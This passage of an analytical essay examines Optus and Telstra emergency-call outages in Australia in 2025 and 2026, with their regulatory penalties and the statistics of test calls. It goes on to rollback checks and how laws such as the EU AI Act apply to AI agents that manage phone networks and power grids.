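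Schott attributed the mistakes to a lack of care and discipline. Surfing Complexity objects that the engineers carried out the chosen procedure as written, and that the review never explains why they chose it. This matters for automation because software would have carried out the same faulty procedure. The company's equipment records also listed the firewall as low risk, and the plan classed the upgrade as having no impact. A system like the one Sharma proposes, which uses such records to decide how strictly to check a change, would have repeated the error.

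### Two outages in 2026

After the outage, Optus immediately halted further changes to its network. A halt can prevent faulty upgrades for a while, but a missed update can also cause an outage. According to SBS News' *Revealed* (2026), Telstra's outage of 8 July 2026 happened because Telstra had missed a software update on a GPS card, which then supplied the wrong date to the equipment that synchronizes the network's clocks. The fault disrupted calls, data, trains and card payments across the country. More than 600 emergency calls failed, and investigators later found eight more. Telstra checked on the callers' welfare and reported no adverse outcomes.

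The independent investigators, Technology Audit Partners, found that Telstra had not treated network timing as critical and lacked the expertise to maintain the equipment. The outage had also begun nearly an hour earlier than Telstra first thought. While repairing the original fault, engineers found a second one that also affected some emergency calls. Pearce reports in *TelSoc Newsletter* that the last problems continued until 11 July.

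On 11 September 2026, Optus's voice service failed in parts of Victoria, South Australia, Tasmania and the Northern Territory for 76 minutes. According to iTnews' *Optus outage attributed to hardware failure at exchange*, faulty hardware caused the outage. Information Age reports that about 190,000 customers couldn't connect a call after two attempts and that 46 emergency calls failed. Police checked on the callers and found nobody who needed further help.

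Emergency calls failed at a similar hourly rate in both Optus outages, about 33 an hour in 2025 and 36 in 2026. The second did much less harm, mainly because it was much shorter. Optus says its monitoring identified the 2026 fault within minutes, which is encouraging. But that fault also blocked ordinary calls, which made it much easier to notice, so the quick detection doesn't show that Optus would now quickly detect a fault that blocked only emergency calls.

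### Fines and the Triple Zero Custodian

On 30 July 2026, the regulator took Optus to court over the 2025 outage. ACMA (2026) alleges that on 1,005 occasions Optus breached its duties to give callers access to the emergency service and to carry their calls to the point where that service takes over. The number is higher than Schott's 455 callers, presumably because many people dialed more than once. Optus has said only that it will respond in due course.

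The maximum penalty is A\$250,000 per contravention. If each occasion counts once, Optus could pay at most about A\$251 million. Pearce (2026), in *TelSoc Newsletter*, puts the maximum at A\$502.5 million, which counts the two duties separately. Actual penalties have been far lower. Optus paid just over A\$12 million for its nationwide outage in 2023, or about A\$5,600 for each of the 2,145 people who could not reach the emergency service. In 2024 Telstra accidentally disabled the connection to an emergency relay service for people with hearing or speech impairments. The connection was down for nearly 13 hours, and Telstra paid A\$18,780.

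For a company, such fines work like the penalty weights in a dispatch program, but they come only after callers have failed to get help.

The Triple Zero Custodian, an office in the communications department, is supposed to find weaknesses earlier. The official review of the 2023 outage recommended creating it because no single body oversaw the whole emergency call system, from the caller's phone to the dispatcher. A law passed in late 2025 lets the Custodian demand information from telecoms companies and ask ACMA to give them binding directions, but the Custodian can't fine a company itself. It first asked for a direction in November 2025, and ACMA gave one to Optus, according to ACMA's *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026).

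On the first day of the Telstra outage, the Custodian reported that some callers had been unable to connect, according to a minister's statement from the Department of Infrastructure. The government therefore had a warning from its own office, but it still relied on Telstra to investigate the calls.

The number of failed emergency calls is disputed. In a survey for a consumer group, one in ten people said that they or a family member had been unable to reach the emergency service by mobile phone during an outage in the past year. Telstra and an industry association criticized the survey. According to TelSoc, Telstra's figure was 4,369 calls that could not reliably connect at some point between April 2025 and March 2026. The survey relies on people's memories and Telstra's figure on its own records, so neither is an independent measurement.

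### Why a clean test record proves so little

Suppose an engineer makes $n$ independent test calls and none fails. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of this happening is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ for which that chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than this, a perfect record would be very unlikely. A single failure raises the bound to about $4.74/n$, so the engineer needs many more calls to reach the same conclusion:

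| Failure rate to rule out | Test calls needed with no failures | Test calls needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 474,000 |

A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean one failed emergency call in Australia about every three days. Ruling out a higher rate takes about 300,000 test calls, which is how many real emergency calls the country makes in nine days.

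The tests must also resemble the conditions that matter. Even 300,000 successful calls on a quiet day would not show whether calls work during an upgrade. For upgrades, the relevant $n$ is the number of upgrades. After 15 successes, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 18%, so Optus had much weaker evidence than it may seem. Even that bound did not apply to the sixteenth upgrade, because the engineer did it differently.

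Learning agents make this harder because each retraining produces a new policy. An operator can't simply add last month's successful calls to this month's if the agent has been retrained in between, because the earlier calls tested a different policy. For very rare failures, engineers therefore need the shields and proofs described earlier, and should use tests mainly to check the assumptions behind them.

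### Checks that would have caught it

Faults are much easier to find when they block a large share of calls. If a path blocks 75% of emergency calls, the chance that five test calls all get through is about 0.1%. An operator could therefore make a few synthetic emergency calls (calls placed by test equipment) after every network change.

It could also reverse the change automatically if at least two of the five calls fail. In the 2025 fault, this rule would have had about a 98% chance of triggering a rollback, assuming the test calls failed independently and as often as real ones. If one test call in 100 fails for unrelated reasons, such as a weak signal, the rule would wrongly reverse about one change in 1,000. A rollback within ten minutes would have limited the outage to around five failed calls instead of 455.

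Australia has planned regular tests, but they are much less frequent. The department's documents describe end-to-end tests every six months, with help from the University of Technology Sydney. A single test at a random time in a six-month period would have had a 0.3% chance of falling within the 14-hour outage. Tests this infrequent are better suited to finding permanent problems, such as phones that can't use camp-on.

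Testing after every change also has drawbacks. Phone models behave differently, so the operator would need to test several. If an agent made 300 changes a day and the operator tested ten models five times each after every change, that would take 15,000 test calls a day, nearly half the number of real emergency calls made daily in Australia. The operator could instead group small changes or limit how many the agent makes. Test calls would also need a separate answering point so that they don't occupy the staff who take real ones. Australian rules require companies to minimize non-genuine emergency calls, and Schott recommended that the industry set up a system for testing phones.

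Rollback helps only if a recent change caused the fault. Telstra's fault came from a missed update, so there was no change to reverse. To find faults like that, operators have to monitor real calls continuously and track emergency calls separately, measuring the share that connect and how long they take to connect, by region and phone model. Since the 2025 outage, Optus has monitored emergency call volumes and failure rates state by state around the clock. This is a clear improvement, though a fault in one town could still go unnoticed in a state's total.

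A power company can apply the same idea without disconnecting anyone. After each change to its circuits or its list of protected sites, it can simulate an order to shed load and check which hospitals would lose power. It can also report hours without power at protected sites separately, because a few hospitals hardly affect the average for all customers.

People also need practice in responding. The Department of Infrastructure's *Exercise Disconnect and Reconnect* (2025) summarizes how ministers, officials and telecoms companies simulated an outage in Canberra on 20 October 2025. Schott favored a small, trained team that can adapt to events, rather than a large document with a plan for every emergency. Optus now requires its call center to escalate any report of a failed emergency call. If that rule had existed during the company's 2025 outage, the first customers to phone could have shortened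 it by hours.

### Does the law reach the software?

Priority rules bind the operator, whatever tools it uses. Nokia's engineers carried out the upgrade, but ACMA is suing Optus. The same reasoning should apply to an outside supplier's AI agent, so an operator can't escape its duty to carry emergency calls by delegating a decision to software. But that duty doesn't specify how to check the software, and a breach may go unnoticed until somebody can't get help.

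The European Union's AI Act also regulates the software itself. It classifies AI as high-risk if it is intended to be a safety component in critical digital infrastructure, which includes public phone networks, or in the supply of electricity. Providers of such systems must manage their risks, test them, design them so that people can oversee them, and report serious incidents, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Operators must monitor the systems and keep their logs.

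It is less clear which software counts. The Act's introductory text, as adopted in 2024, describes these safety components as systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but are not necessary for the infrastructure to function. An AI monitor that looks for failed emergency calls could fit that description. An AI scheduler that the network cannot run without might not, although a fault in it could block far more calls. However, the Act's general definition suggests that the scheduler would count, because it includes components whose failure endangers people's health or safety. Conventional dispatch programs are probably outside the Act, because the European Commission's 2025 guidelines exclude some established methods of mathematical optimization from the definition of AI.

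None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them for critical infrastructure until 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then will generally have to comply only if their design later changes significantly. An agent such as Deutsche Telekom's RAN Guardian can therefore already adjust live masts without meeting the high-risk requirements, even if it would later count as high-risk. The company's duties on access to emergency services still apply.

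Cybersecurity agencies have given the most specific advice. In December 2025, the US agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and several partners published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, which covers systems that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to keep people in charge of important decisions, test AI before connecting it to live equipment and make sure operations can continue safely if the AI fails. They consider language models almost certainly unsuitable for making safety decisions in such systems. The advice is voluntary and fits power grids better than phone networks.

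Industry regulators have been more general. NERC's reliability standards bind North American utilities whatever software they use, but its 2024 white paper on AI in real-time grid operations is not mandatory. In Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem issued guidance on the ethical use of AI in 2025 that created no new obligations. The telecoms regulator, Ofcom, says in its 2025/26 AI strategy that its rules are largely technology-neutral, and companies generally don't need its permission to use AI.

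Emergency call laws protect a named class but don't specify how to test the software that could harm it. The AI Act and the guidance cover software, but they don't require operators to measure failures separately for emergency callers or hospitals, or set a maximum failure rate for either group. An operator could therefore comply with the AI rules while monitoring only national totals.

A law could close much of this gap without regulating AI specifically. It could require operators to publish connection rates for emergency calls by region, and to make test calls after any change that could affect emergency calls, whether an engineer or an AI agent made it. Australia could consider this in its current review of its emergency call legislation, to which Telstra (2026) submitted proposals in June.
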